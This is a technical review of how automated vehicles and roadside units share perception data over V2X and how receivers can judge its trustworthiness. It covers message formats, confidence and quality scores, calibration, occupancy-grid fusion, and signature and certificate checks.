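# Trust and provenance of perception data shared between vehicles and roadside units in automated driving

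## What vehicles and roadside units share, and why it needs checking

Collaborative perception combines perception data from several vehicles or roadside units. It lets an automated vehicle take account of road users that are too far away or too hidden for its own cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar to detect. The data travel over V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. A roadside unit is fixed equipment beside the road that exchanges messages with passing vehicles and may have its own sensors and perception software. A sender is any vehicle or roadside unit that transmits perception data.

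An automated vehicle is about to turn left across oncoming traffic at an intersection, but a lorry blocks its view. A roadside unit on the signal mast can see past the lorry, detects a car approaching at 50 km/h, and broadcasts the car's position and speed. The turning vehicle is the ego vehicle, meaning the receiving vehicle whose perception and decisions are under discussion. It has no measurement of its own for the oncoming car, so its only reason to wait is the roadside unit's message. If the roadside unit had missed the car, the ego vehicle would have had no reason to wait.

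In *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026), the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) simulated a similar scene with a pedestrian in place of the car. Delivery trucks hid the pedestrian from an automated vehicle that intended to turn left, while roadside equipment broadcast the pedestrian's position. Pedestrian collisions fell by up to 98 percent in the scenarios tested. FHWA lists trials with varying delay, lost packets and sensor errors as future work, so the figure is best read as the benefit of accurate reports that arrive in time.

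Two standard messages carry such reports. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines the Collective Perception Message (CPM), which lists perceived objects and can also describe the sender's sensors and the regions they cover. The North American counterpart is the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM). SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), usually cited as J3224, sets out the service for both vehicles and roadside units. Both messages go beyond the older kind, in which a vehicle broadcasts only its own state. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer principle as "I share what I see". The oncoming car in the scene can therefore be reported even if it has no radio, and so can a pedestrian.

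### Raw data, features or object lists

The CPM and the SDSM support late fusion, in which each sender runs its own detector and transmits a list of objects, and the receiver matches the entries with its own detections. The lists are small. Todisco and colleagues count 13 bytes per object for basic information. Using their figures for headers and security data, a vehicle's message about 20 objects takes 549 bytes with the full certificate, which is included once a second, and 397 bytes without it. Ten messages a second come to about 33 kbit/s.

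For each entry in an object list, a receiver can check that the reported car is on a lane, that its speed fits its successive positions, and that it does not overlap with something the ego vehicle has already located. The measurements behind the entry stay with the sender. Merging the lists therefore cannot recover an object that every local detector missed, as *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of about 400 publications, points out (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

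Small lists can still crowd a shared channel. Todisco and colleagues simulated a motorway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, all of them sending. When each vehicle sent every object every 100 milliseconds, reception dropped with distance faster than under any of the sparser schemes they tried. An early-2026 draft revision of the ETSI standard prioritises the objects with the highest "value of information" and limits how many are sent according to the available radio capacity. An object's absence from a list therefore does not prove that the sender failed to detect it.

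In early fusion, the opposite choice, the sender transmits raw camera images or lidar points, and the receiver runs its own detector on the combined data. The receiver can then inspect nearly everything, for instance whether enough laser returns lie on the supposed car, or whether other beams pass through the space it should fill. Sending raw data takes a lot of bandwidth. A lidar that produces a million points a second, at 16 bytes a point, generates 128 Mbit/s. IEEE 802.11p, the radio standard underlying Europe's short-range system, supports raw rates of 3 to 27 Mbit/s on a channel that all stations in range share. The sender and receiver must also agree closely on time and position, since a small error in either makes the combined geometry inconsistent. Hu and colleagues treat early fusion mainly as a near-upper bound on what sharing could achieve under ideal conditions.

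Intermediate fusion lies between the two. The sender transmits features, which are the numbers a neural network computes partway to a detection, commonly arranged as a bird's-eye-view grid. The receiver aligns this grid with its own, and its network completes the detection. Compression and selective sending can reduce the amount of data sent to far less than raw data would require, while the features keep some evidence that is lost in an object list. But the numbers have little meaning outside the networks that learned to use them, so a receiver cannot read "car, 40 metres, approaching" from a feature grid and test it against a map. It can examine the grid statistically, or compare its own detections with and without the sender's contribution.

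*Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026), a survey from the University of California, San Diego, describes intermediate fusion as the dominant approach in modern systems. That is a fair description of the research literature, but outside it late fusion has the advantage, because equipment from different makers can exchange object lists without sharing a neural network. The standards bodies have chosen late fusion for this reason, and neither the CPM nor the SDSM is a format for neural-network features. An attack or defence that works on features may therefore have no direct equivalent for the messages that roadside units broadcast, so the evidence for each kind of sharing needs separate treatment.

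### Four questions about one report

When the report of the oncoming car arrives, the receiver has to establish who sent it, when a sensor made the measurement, where the data came from, and whether the report is true.

The roadside unit adds a digital signature to its message using a secret key, and the ego vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key in a certificate. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certified key signed this content and that nobody altered it on the way. The certificate also specifies what its holder may send. Under the ETSI specification, a receiver discards a CPM that does not fit those permissions, but in the 2023 version the permission field specific to CPMs contains only a version number, with no grade for sensor quality. A vehicle's signature may reveal little about the sender's identity, because a vehicle normally signs with a pseudonym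 certificate, which is short-lived and conceals any lasting identity.

The signed content includes the time of measurement, which comes from the sender's own clock. If that clock is wrong, the signature is still valid. At 50 km/h the oncoming car covers 14 metres in a second, and the interval between CPMs can range from 100 milliseconds to 1 second. A position that was correct when measured can be wrong by several car lengths when the ego vehicle commits to the turn.

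Provenance is the record of which station, sensors, processing steps and times produced a piece of data. When a roadside unit reports a car, the ETSI standard does not guarantee that the unit's own camera detected it. The standard allows a station to compile its CPMs from a local map database, which may also hold objects from other stations' messages. The roadside unit could therefore be repeating what a passing vehicle reported a moment earlier. If the ego vehicle receives both messages, it has two signed reports of the same measurement, and counting them as independent detections would be a mistake.

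A signature cannot prove that a message's content is true. ETSI lists a validity check on the content of received CPMs as an optional function. According to the specification, a receiver with enough independent and intact sources may be able to identify data manipulated or corrupted at the source. The turning scene may have no such sources. The lorry blocks the ego vehicle's view, which makes the report valuable but also prevents the ego vehicle from checking it. The view from other vehicles queuing on the same side may also be blocked.

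Research on trust makes a similar distinction. *Research on trust mechanism of C-V2X* (Xi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on V2X over cellular radio, separates entity-centric trust, which is based on the sender's attributes and past behaviour, from data-centric trust, which is based on the consistency, timeliness and quality of the information. It also describes schemes that combine the two. A receiver needs both, because even a sender with an excellent record can send wrong data.

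### Honest error and compromise

A report may be false even though nobody intended to deceive. If wind or a careless repair turns the roadside camera by one degree, an object 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres to the side of its true position. That is roughly half a lane, enough to put an oncoming car in the wrong lane. Fog shortens a camera's range, so the approaching car may be missing from the list. Bad localisation has a broader effect because positions in a CPM are offsets from the sender's reference position. A vehicle that places itself two metres too far north will place everything it reports two metres too far north as well.

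A compromised sender is one whose software, keys or data an attacker controls. Its reports can pass the same signature check. The attacker can choose which object to invent or leave out, keep the invented motion smooth, and wait until the false report matters. In an intermediate case, the attacker manipulates only what the sensor measures. *Security in Collaborative Driving* explains that laser signals aimed at a lidar can make it register obstacles that are not there. The sender's software and keys are then intact, but its reports include the false obstacles.

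A car missing from the shared list of objects is equally dangerous to an ego vehicle in the middle of a turn whether fog or an attacker removed it. The cause does affect how the problem can be detected and what to do about it. A fixed calibration error leaves a steady offset that other observers can measure over many reports, and a technician can correct it. An attacker can behave well for weeks before sending false data, and the remedy is to exclude the sender from the network. Agreement between senders doesn't rule out honest error, because the same fog affects every camera at the intersection.

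Roadside units and vehicles also differ as sources. iMOVE (2026), a report on an Australian research project, describes a typical roadside unit at a signal-controlled intersection in Chippendale, New South Wales, which detects vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with a lidar and broadcasts them as CPMs. Because such a unit stays in one place, its operator can survey its position once and check its calibration against kerbs and lane markings. There is also a known organisation to call when something is wrong. A vehicle has to estimate its position continuously, and it changes its identifiers to protect the driver's privacy. To reconstruct whole trips in *CAMASA*, a dataset of V2X messages from production cars in Modena, Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues (2026) first had to link these changing identifiers.

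Roadside units have advantages, but they also concentrate risk. Because a unit overlooks the whole intersection, every connected vehicle that turns there may depend on it, often for the same hidden stretch of road. A misaligned unit sends the same error to every vehicle that passes until somebody notices, whereas a vehicle with a misaligned sensor drives away after a few seconds. A compromised unit can mislead many vehicles at once.

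### Where object lists are on the air

Europe has the equipment but mostly uses it for messages other than CPMs. Böhm (2025), in *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe*, a presentation on the C-Roads programme of road authorities and operators, counted about 3,000 roadside units and 2.5 million equipped vehicles. CINEA, a European Commission agency, lists warnings of roadworks, bad weather and slow or stationary vehicles as typical services. The Modena dataset holds more than 40 million messages in which cars report their own state and 2 million hazard warnings. The platform recorded only those two types, so the dataset cannot show that CPMs were absent, but a recent experiment is consistent with cars not sending them. In *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026), a Volkswagen ID.4 sent its own status while the researchers' infrastructure supplied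 the CPMs. Traffic Technology Today reported in April 2026 that Martina Ferrara Snider of the industry partnership ERTICO still considered current pilots fragmented and small-scale.

In the United States, connected intersections mainly broadcast their own status, such as signal phase and timing, according to *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified CIs*, a report on validating such intersections. The SDSM has appeared in demonstrations, including one in Atlanta in 2025 where, FHWA reports, an automated vehicle yielded to a pedestrian hidden behind an emergency vehicle. A companion standard for detection by infrastructure was due in August 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development*. Todisco and colleagues report several collective-perception pilots in China, and 5GAA's *China Brings Connected Vehicles to Life in Shanghai* (2025) describes live V2X demonstrations,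 though 5GAA is an industry association that promotes the technology. In Japan, where traffic keeps left, Toyota's *Right-turn Collision Caution(using road-to-vehicle communication)* covers the mirror image of the turning scene. It is one of several roadside-assisted functions that Toyota has offered on some new models since 2015, and it warns a human driver, who can still check the road.

Automated vehicles in routine service show little sign of depending on received object lists. Robotaxi fleets such as Waymo's have driven hundreds of millions of miles, and *Security in Collaborative Driving* treats cooperation with other vehicles and infrastructure as an emerging extension of such driving. The nearest production case is an optional Volkswagen assistant, described in *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025), that can use information received by radio to slow the car for the end of a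 traffic queue that is not yet visible. Germany's Shuttle2X, a research project described in *Collective Perception for Autonomous Shuttles via 5G NR Sidelink* (2025), goes further by connecting autonomous shuttles to roadside perception. Todisco and colleagues conclude that practical deployment of collective perception in general still has to wait for large-scale field experiments.

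## Perceived objects, occupancy grids and confidence scores

The details in a CPM determine how much of a report the receiver can check. ETSI published version 2.1.1 of the specification in June 2023, and a standards catalogue still listed it as current in mid-2026. *The Value of Disagreement* (Lyu, Pesch and O'Driscoll, 2026), a paper on choosing which objects to send, was still based on that version in November.

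### The entry for one object

Every CPM contains a reference time and a reference position, and gives each object's position as an offset from that reference position. A vehicle's reference position is the point on the ground at the centre of its front edge, while a roadside unit sets its own. Each object's entry must contain an identifier, the time of measurement and the position of the centre of the object's bounding box. Everything else is optional. *PerceivedObject*, a version of the format for the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), has optional fields for speed, acceleration, orientation, size, class, a quality score, how long the sender has known the object, and the sensors involved. Two valid entries for the same pedestrian can therefore give a receiver very different amounts of information to check.

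Each position, speed, acceleration or angle comes with a confidence value, which ETSI defines as the estimated accuracy at a confidence level of 95 percent. For example, if a roadside unit reports a pedestrian 12.0 metres east of its reference point with a confidence value of 0.5 metres, it estimates that the true offset lies between 11.5 and 12.5 metres in 95 of 100 such cases. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is 0.5 divided by 1.96, or about 0.26 metres. The sender replaces the confidence value with the code "unavailable" if it has no estimate, or "out of range" if the error is too large for the field. According to ETSI's data dictionary, a receiver cannot trust an acceleration marked "out of range".

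The 95 percent applies to each number separately, so the chance that the east and north offsets are both within their limits can be as low as 90 percent. Separate limits also leave out the correlation between the east and north errors. A camera often measures direction better than distance. Suppose a pedestrian is north-east of the camera, and the measured position has a standard deviation of 1 metre along the line of sight and 0.2 metres across it. The standard deviations east and north are then both 0.72 metres. A receiver with only those two numbers would treat the uncertainty as 0.72 metres in every direction, which is more than three times the true value across the line of sight.

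To recover the full ellipse of uncertainty, the receiver also needs the correlation between the two errors, which is 0.92 here. A CPM may include up to four correlation matrices for each object. The receiver can combine these with the standard deviations to rebuild the covariance matrix, which describes the ellipse, as Σ = D·R·D, where D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and R is the correlation matrix.

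These numbers do not capture a constant error that the sender is unaware of. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Technical Report on CPM Object Quality* (2021), an industry study that prepared this part of the standard, distinguishes precision, the scatter of repeated measurements, from trueness, how close their average comes to the real value. Covariance measures only precision, so a roadside unit with a misaligned camera can report positions well to one side of the true ones and still give a confidence value of 0.3 metres. The confidence value also covers only the offset, not the error in the sender's own satellite position. In the simulations of *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a receiver adds the offset to that position.

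The sender may list several candidate classes for an object, with percentages that add up to at most 100, for example 60% pedestrian and 35% cyclist. A group of pedestrians can share one entry that states how many there are.

The message includes only some of the objects the sender has detected. Under the standard's default rules, a car qualifies when it is new or when, since its last inclusion, it has moved more than 4 metres, its speed has changed by more than 0.5 metres per second, its direction has changed by at least 4 degrees, or a second has passed. Pedestrians, cyclists and animals qualify when they are new, and the sender should include all of them together once any one of them has been left out for half a second. Roadside units may use their own rules. The message also gives the total number of objects the sender knows of, so a receiver can tell that some are missing, but not where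 they are. Lyu and colleagues point out that a noisy track of a car can cross the thresholds repeatedly and take up space needed for a more relevant object.

According to *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026), vehicles following SAE's standard for the SDSM send all the objects they detect, whereas ETSI's rules select some of them. A missing entry in an SDSM is therefore stronger evidence that the sender detected nothing, provided the receiver knows where the sender's sensors could detect objects. How accurate an entry must be depends on its use, so SAE's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) sorts applications by the type and accuracy of the data they need.

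### Perception regions and shadows

An object list describes what the sender found. A receiver also needs information about which areas the sensors covered before it can conclude that a stretch of road is empty. The CPM has two optional parts for this. The first gives each sensor's type, the area it covers and usually a perception region confidence, which is the sender's confidence that it correctly detects both objects and empty space in that area. A sender normally repeats this part once a second. The second part lists up to eight perception regions where the current situation differs from the general description. Where two regions from the same sensor overlap, the later one in the list applies.

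Objects block the view, so each description includes a yes-or-no field for shadowing. If the field is "true", the stated confidence does not hold behind objects, and the receiver works out the hidden areas itself. It draws straight lines from the sensor's mounting point past the outermost corners of each reported object to the limit of the sensor's range. The area between the lines and behind the object is in shadow. For example, a van 2 metres wide whose rear is 10 metres ahead of the sensor hides a strip 6 metres wide at 30 metres from the sensor.

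For a sensor on a mast, the calculation of the hidden area has to include height. If the sensor is 6 metres up and the far top edge of a lorry is 4 metres high and 30 metres away, the line of sight over that edge drops 2 metres by the time it reaches the lorry and comes down to 1.7 metres about 65 metres from the mast. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is therefore completely hidden from the sensor anywhere in the roughly 35 metres directly behind the lorry.

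The shadowing rule does not fit every sensor. Radar can sometimes measure two vehicles driving one behind the other, and the sender can then add a perception region in which shadowing does not apply. The calculation also depends on the object list, which may be incomplete. If a CPM leaves out a parked lorry because nothing about it has changed, a receiver that uses only this message calculates no shadow for the lorry and may treat the space behind it as clear. ETSI therefore requires receivers to keep track of objects from earlier messages. Object dimensions are optional, and without them the receiver has to assume a width for the shadow.

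The shared data may therefore show no pedestrian for at least four reasons. The space may be empty, it may be in shadow or out of range, the sender may have left the pedestrian out to save capacity, or its detector may have failed. The region data help identify shadow and range limits, but for failed detections they provide only a general confidence figure.

### The object perception quality score

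The standard's single number for whether an object is really there is the object perception quality, an integer from 0 to 15. It combines three ingredients. The detection confidence c is a number between 0 and 1 from the sender's own detector. The detection success d is 1 if the latest measurement found the object and 0 if it did not. The object's age is the time since the sender first detected it. The sender computes the score as follows:

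1. It keeps a moving average E of the detection confidence. At the first detection E₀ = c₀, and afterwards Eₜ = α·cₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁. The smoothing factor α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes old measurements fade faster.
2. It multiplies the average by 15 and rounds down, which gives the confidence rating r_c.
3. It does the same with the detection success, which gives the success rating r_d.
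4. It awards one point for each full 100 milliseconds of age, up to 15, which gives the age rating r_a.
5. It takes the weighted mean (w_d·r_d + w_c·r_c + w_a·r_a) / (w_d + w_c + w_a) and rounds down.

For example, suppose three successive measurements have confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and successes of 1, 1 and 0. With α = 0.5, the average confidence ends at 0.6, which gives a rating of 9. The average success ends at 0.5, which gives 7.5 and rounds down to 7. The age of 200 milliseconds gives a rating of 2. With equal weights, the mean of the three ratings is 6.

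The result depends on the smoothing factor and the weights. With α = 0.2, the same measurements give ratings of 11, 12 and 2, and a score of 8. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, which devised the formula, left these settings for later agreement, and the 2023 standard does not fix them either. Two honest manufacturers can therefore send different scores for identical detections. The score is also not a probability, so 6 out of 15 does not mean a 40 percent chance that the object exists.

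The age rating lowers the scores of newly detected objects. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van and a roadside unit immediately detects the child with a confidence of 0.95. The ratings are 14, 15 and, for age, 0, so with equal weights the score is 9. A parked car detected with the same confidence scores 14 once the unit has watched it for two seconds. By default a sender includes only objects that score above 3, and with equal weights any first detection scores at least 5, so the child's entry is still sent. If the sender gave age eight times the weight of each of the other two ratings, the child would score 2 and the entry would not be sent. The consortium warned that a heavy weight on age would keep the scores of new objects low even when detection confidence was very high. A receiver that set its own threshold at, say, 10 would also filter out road users who have just appeared,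 and these leave it the least time to react.

A lying sender can simply write 15. The message contains neither the detector's confidences nor the record of successes, so a receiver cannot recompute the score. Under equal weights, an object with an age of zero can score at most 10, but the receiver cannot rely on this limit to detect a false score because it does not know the weights and the sender can invent the age too. The consortium wanted the age to be compulsory so that receivers could interpret the score correctly, but ETSI made both the age and the score optional.

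Early drafts of the formula also counted the sensors that had detected the object. The consortium dropped this count because a station with a single good sensor could never have reached the full score. Using the share of a station's sensors instead would have penalised stations with many. An object that lidar, radar and camera all detect can therefore score the same as one that only a camera detects. A receiver can tell the difference only from the list of sensors in the entry, if the sender includes it.

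The evidence for the formula is modest. The consortium tested it in simulation, using artificial detection confidences based on the object's distance, and looked at how smoothly the score responded. The consortium concluded that the score is suitable for comparison with a configurable threshold, and dropped its initial idea of making the score the most important indicator of an object's reliability.

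### Existence, class and position

Three kinds of confidence are easy to confuse. Existence confidence concerns whether there is an object, and appears in a CPM as the object perception quality. Class confidence concerns what type of object it is, and appears as a percentage for each class. Positional accuracy concerns how far the stated position may be from the true one, and appears as the 95 percent confidence values.

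Confidence in an object's existence, position and class can vary independently. A radar may show clearly that something is moving beside a bus and measure its distance to within a few centimetres, but provide little evidence of whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian. A camera may classify a life-size picture of a person on an advertisement as a pedestrian with 98 percent confidence, though no pedestrian is there. Existence and position usually matter more than class for braking, but class matters for predicting what the object will do next.

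Many neural-network detectors attach a single score to each box, so they do not separate the three. Some research systems do. In *Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent 3D Detection via Hybrid Collaboration* (2025), each shared box consists of ten numbers: seven for position, size and direction, one for the confidence that the object exists, and two for the uncertainty of its position, one along each horizontal axis.

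None of the three scores can identify a specific missed object. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) sorts the errors of collaborative detectors into missed objects, misplaced objects and additional objects that do not exist. Low positional accuracy can warn of a misplaced object, and a low existence score can warn of an additional one. A missed object has no entry, so it has no score of its own. Only the perception region confidence applies to it, and that score describes a whole area.

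### Calibration

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the sender is right. *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls a detector well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers run the detector on labelled data, group the detections into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct detections. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated detector follows the diagonal.

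The usual summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines it, this is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the bins so that fuller bins count for more. In symbols, ECE = Σ w·|a − c|, where a is the fraction of a bin's detections that were correct, c is their average confidence, and w is the bin's share of all detections. For example, suppose there are two bins of 100 detections each. If the first has an average confidence of 0.9 and 75 correct detections, and the second has an average confidence of 0.6 and 60 correct detections, the error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

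Calibration is harder to measure for object detectors because the result depends on how far a predicted box must overlap the real object to count as correct. A detector can be well calibrated under a loose rule and badly calibrated under a strict one. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, notes that detection confidence mixes with the quality of localisation, and describes a version of the calibration error that accounts for this. Missed objects have no confidence score, so they do not appear in any of the bins used to calculate calibration error.

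When several senders share object lists, differences in their calibration are a problem in themselves. Non-maximum suppression, a common way to merge boxes, keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards others that overlap it, so it keeps an overconfident detector's box even when another is better. Xu and colleagues tested this on OPV2V, a simulated dataset in which two to seven vehicles share lidar data. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections, and required an overlap of 0.7 between the predicted and real boxes.

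One vehicle alone reached 0.602. Sharing object lists raised this to 0.781 when all vehicles ran the same detector, but only to 0.723 when their detectors had different designs. In the proposed remedy, each vehicle corrects its own confidence scores with a curve fitted beforehand on a public dataset, and the receiver then favours boxes that agree with their neighbours. This brought the mixed fleet to 0.784, but because the remedy changes both the scores and the merging rule, the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration. Mixing detector designs hurt intermediate fusion more, lowering its result from 0.815 to 0.571, below the 0.602 reached without sharing.

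*CoRA* (2025) takes up the idea in a collaborative detector that combines features with object lists and adjusts the scores from both before merging the boxes. Its main metric is again average precision, and few studies seem to measure calibration directly after collaboration. *V2X-QA* (2026) does, though for a language model that answers questions about traffic scenes. The model's calibration error was about 0.039 with either the vehicle's view or the roadside view alone and higher with both, so combining views can evidently make confidence less reliable even when it adds information.

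A correction fitted on one dataset may also fail on another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on one chest X-ray dataset and applied it to another. This method divides a network's raw outputs by one constant before turning them into confidences. The calibration error changed little and inconsistently, while confidence in wrong answers rose. X-rays are very different from traffic data, but the result is relevant to the plan to calibrate every vehicle on one public dataset, because a correction fitted on clear days may not hold in fog.

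Developers can instead use conformal prediction, in which they measure a model's errors on held-out examples and then set a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. In *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (2024), a prediction model's 90 percent confidence regions contained a road user's whole future path only 31 percent of the time, and a conformal method raised this to between 86 and 93 percent. *UNCAP* (2025) uses the same approach to calibrate the confidence of each object that cooperating vehicles report to one another.

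*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the allowed error equally among a two-dimensional box's four coordinates, so covering the whole box with 95 percent probability requires covering each coordinate with 98.75 percent probability. A guarantee across all classes together can hold even when coverage for pedestrians, who may be rare in the data, falls below the promised level. Using separate margins for each class addresses this. None of these methods prevents a dishonest sender from replacing a calibrated score just before signing the message.

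### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the road area into cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. It is useful for merging reports because it represents empty and unseen space as well as objects. A receiver can build one from object lists by marking the cells under each reported box as occupied, the other cells in the sender's view as free, and the cells blocked from its view as unseen.

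The calculation is simplest in log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is occupied. With no information p is 0.5 and L is 0. Each new report about the cell then adds one term:

L_new = L_old + ln( P(report | occupied) / P(report | free) )

Suppose each sender reports an occupied cell as occupied 90 percent of the time, and a free cell as occupied 20 percent of the time. A report of "occupied" then adds ln(0.9 / 0.2), or 1.50, to the cell's log-odds of being occupied, and a report of "free" adds ln(0.1 / 0.8), or −2.08. If one sender reports a pedestrian's cell as occupied, the probability rises from 50 to 82 percent. A second such report raises it to 95 percent. If a third sender with a clear view then reports the cell as free, the probability drops to 72 percent, and it would be the same if the reports had arrived in a different order.

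A sender that cannot see the cell must add 0, which leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose the probability is 82 percent after the first report, and a vehicle whose view of the pedestrian is blocked then sends an object list with no pedestrian in it. If the receiver treats this omission as a report of "free", the probability falls to 36 percent, and the grid shows a real pedestrian as more likely absent than present. The grid therefore has to keep "unknown" separate from "free", and the shadowing calculation has to come before the merging.

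The update also assumes the reports are independent. If the receiver counts a relayed detection as a second report, one measurement produces the 95 percent that should require two measurements. Shared blind spots and weather have a similar effect. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (2023) found that repeated Bayesian updates of this kind produced overconfident maps from camera images even when the confidence for each image was well calibrated. Plain averaging tended to give better calibration.

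A probability near 0.5 can also result from conflicting reports. If two senders are each right 90 percent of the time about both free and occupied cells, and one reports "occupied" and the other "free", the reports cancel out and the cell returns to exactly 0.5, the same as a cell that nobody has observed. To expose conflicts, a receiver has to store them separately, for instance by counting the "occupied" and "free" reports for each cell.

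Lyu and colleagues compared a station's own measurements with the data it received by radio, using recorded traffic extended with simulated communication. Confident but conflicting estimates made up about 0.4 to 0.5 percent of all object states. The paper describes four causes: an error in a sender's satellite position, a late update, a receiver matching a report to the wrong object, and differences in viewpoint or calibration. The estimate assumes that all vehicles have identical sensors and that radio communication is perfect, which partly removes these causes, so the rate on real roads is probably higher.

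Some disagreements may never reach the receiver, because a rule for saving radio capacity can remove the evidence of them. In an illustrative example chosen by Lyu and colleagues, a sender has room for only two of three objects, one of which is a pedestrian whose sideways position is in dispute. Two existing formulas for the value of information leave the pedestrian out. Their own formula adds a bonus that grows as the overlap between the two position estimates shrinks, and it includes the pedestrian.

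### A roundabout assessed cell by cell

*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, July 2026) applies this kind of grid to a roundabout. Its validation combines the driving simulator CARLA with tests that connect a real vehicle to the simulation. Six connected vehicles share their positions and the objects they detect. The method estimates each vehicle's position, works out which cells it can see, and merges the observations by the Bayesian update. It restarts from a probability of 0.5 at every time step.

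The experiment compared one vehicle alone with groups of three and six, with added position errors whose standard deviations ranged from 0 to 2 metres. Six vehicles, three group sizes and five noise levels gave 90 evaluations. Recall is the share of truly occupied cells that the grid marks as occupied, and precision is the share of cells marked as occupied that are truly occupied.

| Measure | One vehicle | Three vehicles | Six vehicles |
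|---|---|---|---|
| Share of area in view, no position error | 0.236 | 0.643 | 0.856 |
| Recall, no position error | 0.817 | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Recall, 2 m position error | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| Precision, no position error | 0.939 | 0.831 | 0.875 |
| Precision, 2 m position error | 0.742 | 0.678 | 0.702 |

The area in view more than tripled and recall improved at every noise level, but precision fell. Without position errors, about 6 percent of the cells that a single vehicle marked as occupied were free, compared with about 12 percent for the group of six. Antonopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to slightly overlapping or redundant detections, and consider the gain in awareness worth the loss of precision. Whether that holds for driving depends on where the false cells lie. A car that appears half a metre too long may not matter, but a false cell in the ego vehicle's path may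 cause needless braking.

The study also describes sharing as more tolerant of position errors. Recall does stay higher for groups of vehicles than for a single vehicle, but it drops more as the error grows to 2 metres, by 0.13 for six vehicles and 0.09 for one. The scores for free cells stay above 0.97 throughout, but a high score is easy to reach because most cells are free at any moment.

The approach is distinctive because it assesses reliability separately for each place. A cell counts as reliable if its occupancy probability is near 0 or 1, and as uncertain if the probability is in between, whether because nobody saw the cell or because the senders disagreed. Hundreds of uncertain cells at the far side of the roundabout may be harmless, while one directly in front of a vehicle can be critical. The paper also proposes counting the cells on which senders contradict each other, which can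 help expose false reports. The published results cover visibility, recall and precision, but not how often warnings based on this count would have been right.

The experiment left out radio effects such as congestion, and it assumed that the receiver had the rates at which each sender reports free cells as occupied and occupied cells as free. A CPM does not contain those error rates, so a real receiver would have to estimate them from the perception region confidence, the quality scores and its previous exchanges with the sender.

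## Signatures, certificates and the exclusion of senders

A receiver can learn how often a sender is wrong only if it knows which messages came from that sender. Digital signatures link messages to their sender, and certificates state what the holder of a signing key may send. Europe and North America both build on IEEE 1609.2, a security standard for V2X. The European version, ETSI's *Security header and certificate formats* (2026), selects some of the IEEE options and adds a few extensions.

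### From signing to acceptance

In the turning scene, the roadside unit has detected the oncoming car and listed it in a CPM. It takes four steps before broadcasting the message:

1. It adds a header with the application identifier for CPMs and the time at which it generated the message. ETSI requires both in every signed message.
2. It computes a hash, a number of fixed length that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the input. ETSI approves two hash functions, SHA-256 and SHA-384. Under IEEE 1609.2 the input also covers the sender's certificate, which ties the signature to that certificate.
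3. It signs the hash with its private key, using the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA).
4. It attaches the signature and either its full certificate or an eight-byte digest of the certificate.

ECDSA uses arithmetic on the points of an elliptic curve. Multiplying a fixed public point G by a secret number d gives the public key Q = d·G, and no known practical method recovers d from Q with today's computers. To sign a hash e, the roadside unit picks a fresh random number k, takes r as the horizontal coordinate of k·G, and computes s = (e + r·d)/k. The signature is the pair (r, s), with both numbers calculated modulo n, the number of distinct multiples of G.

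The ego vehicle computes e from the message it received, then checks that the point (e/s)·G + (r/s)·Q has the x-coordinate r. A genuine signature passes because this point equals ((e + r·d)/s)·G, which is k·G. If someone changed the message in transit, the ego vehicle computes a different e and the check fails.

The ego vehicle has to check the certificate too. An authorization authority signed the roadside unit's certificate, and a root authority signed the authorization authority's. The ego vehicle follows this chain up to a root it already trusts. It checks that each certificate is valid at the current time and place, and that each issuer had the right to grant the permissions in the certificate it signed. It then compares the message with the application identifier and permissions in the sender's certificate, and discards the message if they do not match. It can store the result of the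 chain check, so later messages under the same certificate need only one signature check each.

A signature takes 64 bytes on a 256-bit curve, 32 each for r and s, and 96 bytes on a 384-bit curve. The certificate is larger, at roughly 150 bytes by Todisco and colleagues' figures, so senders usually replace it with the digest. The 2026 version of the ETSI format is the first to allow implicit certificates. An explicit certificate contains the public key and the issuer's signature, while an implicit one contains a single value from which the receiver reconstructs the key. This saves space, but every receiver now has to handle both kinds.

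The number of signatures to check grows with traffic. On a motorway with 150 sending vehicles per kilometre, a receiver with a range of 300 metres in both directions receives messages from 90 vehicles. If each sends ten CPMs a second, the receiver has to check 900 signatures a second, or one every 1.1 milliseconds, in addition to handling other types of message. A receiver with less capacity has to prioritise, for instance by first checking the messages that could affect its next manoeuvre.

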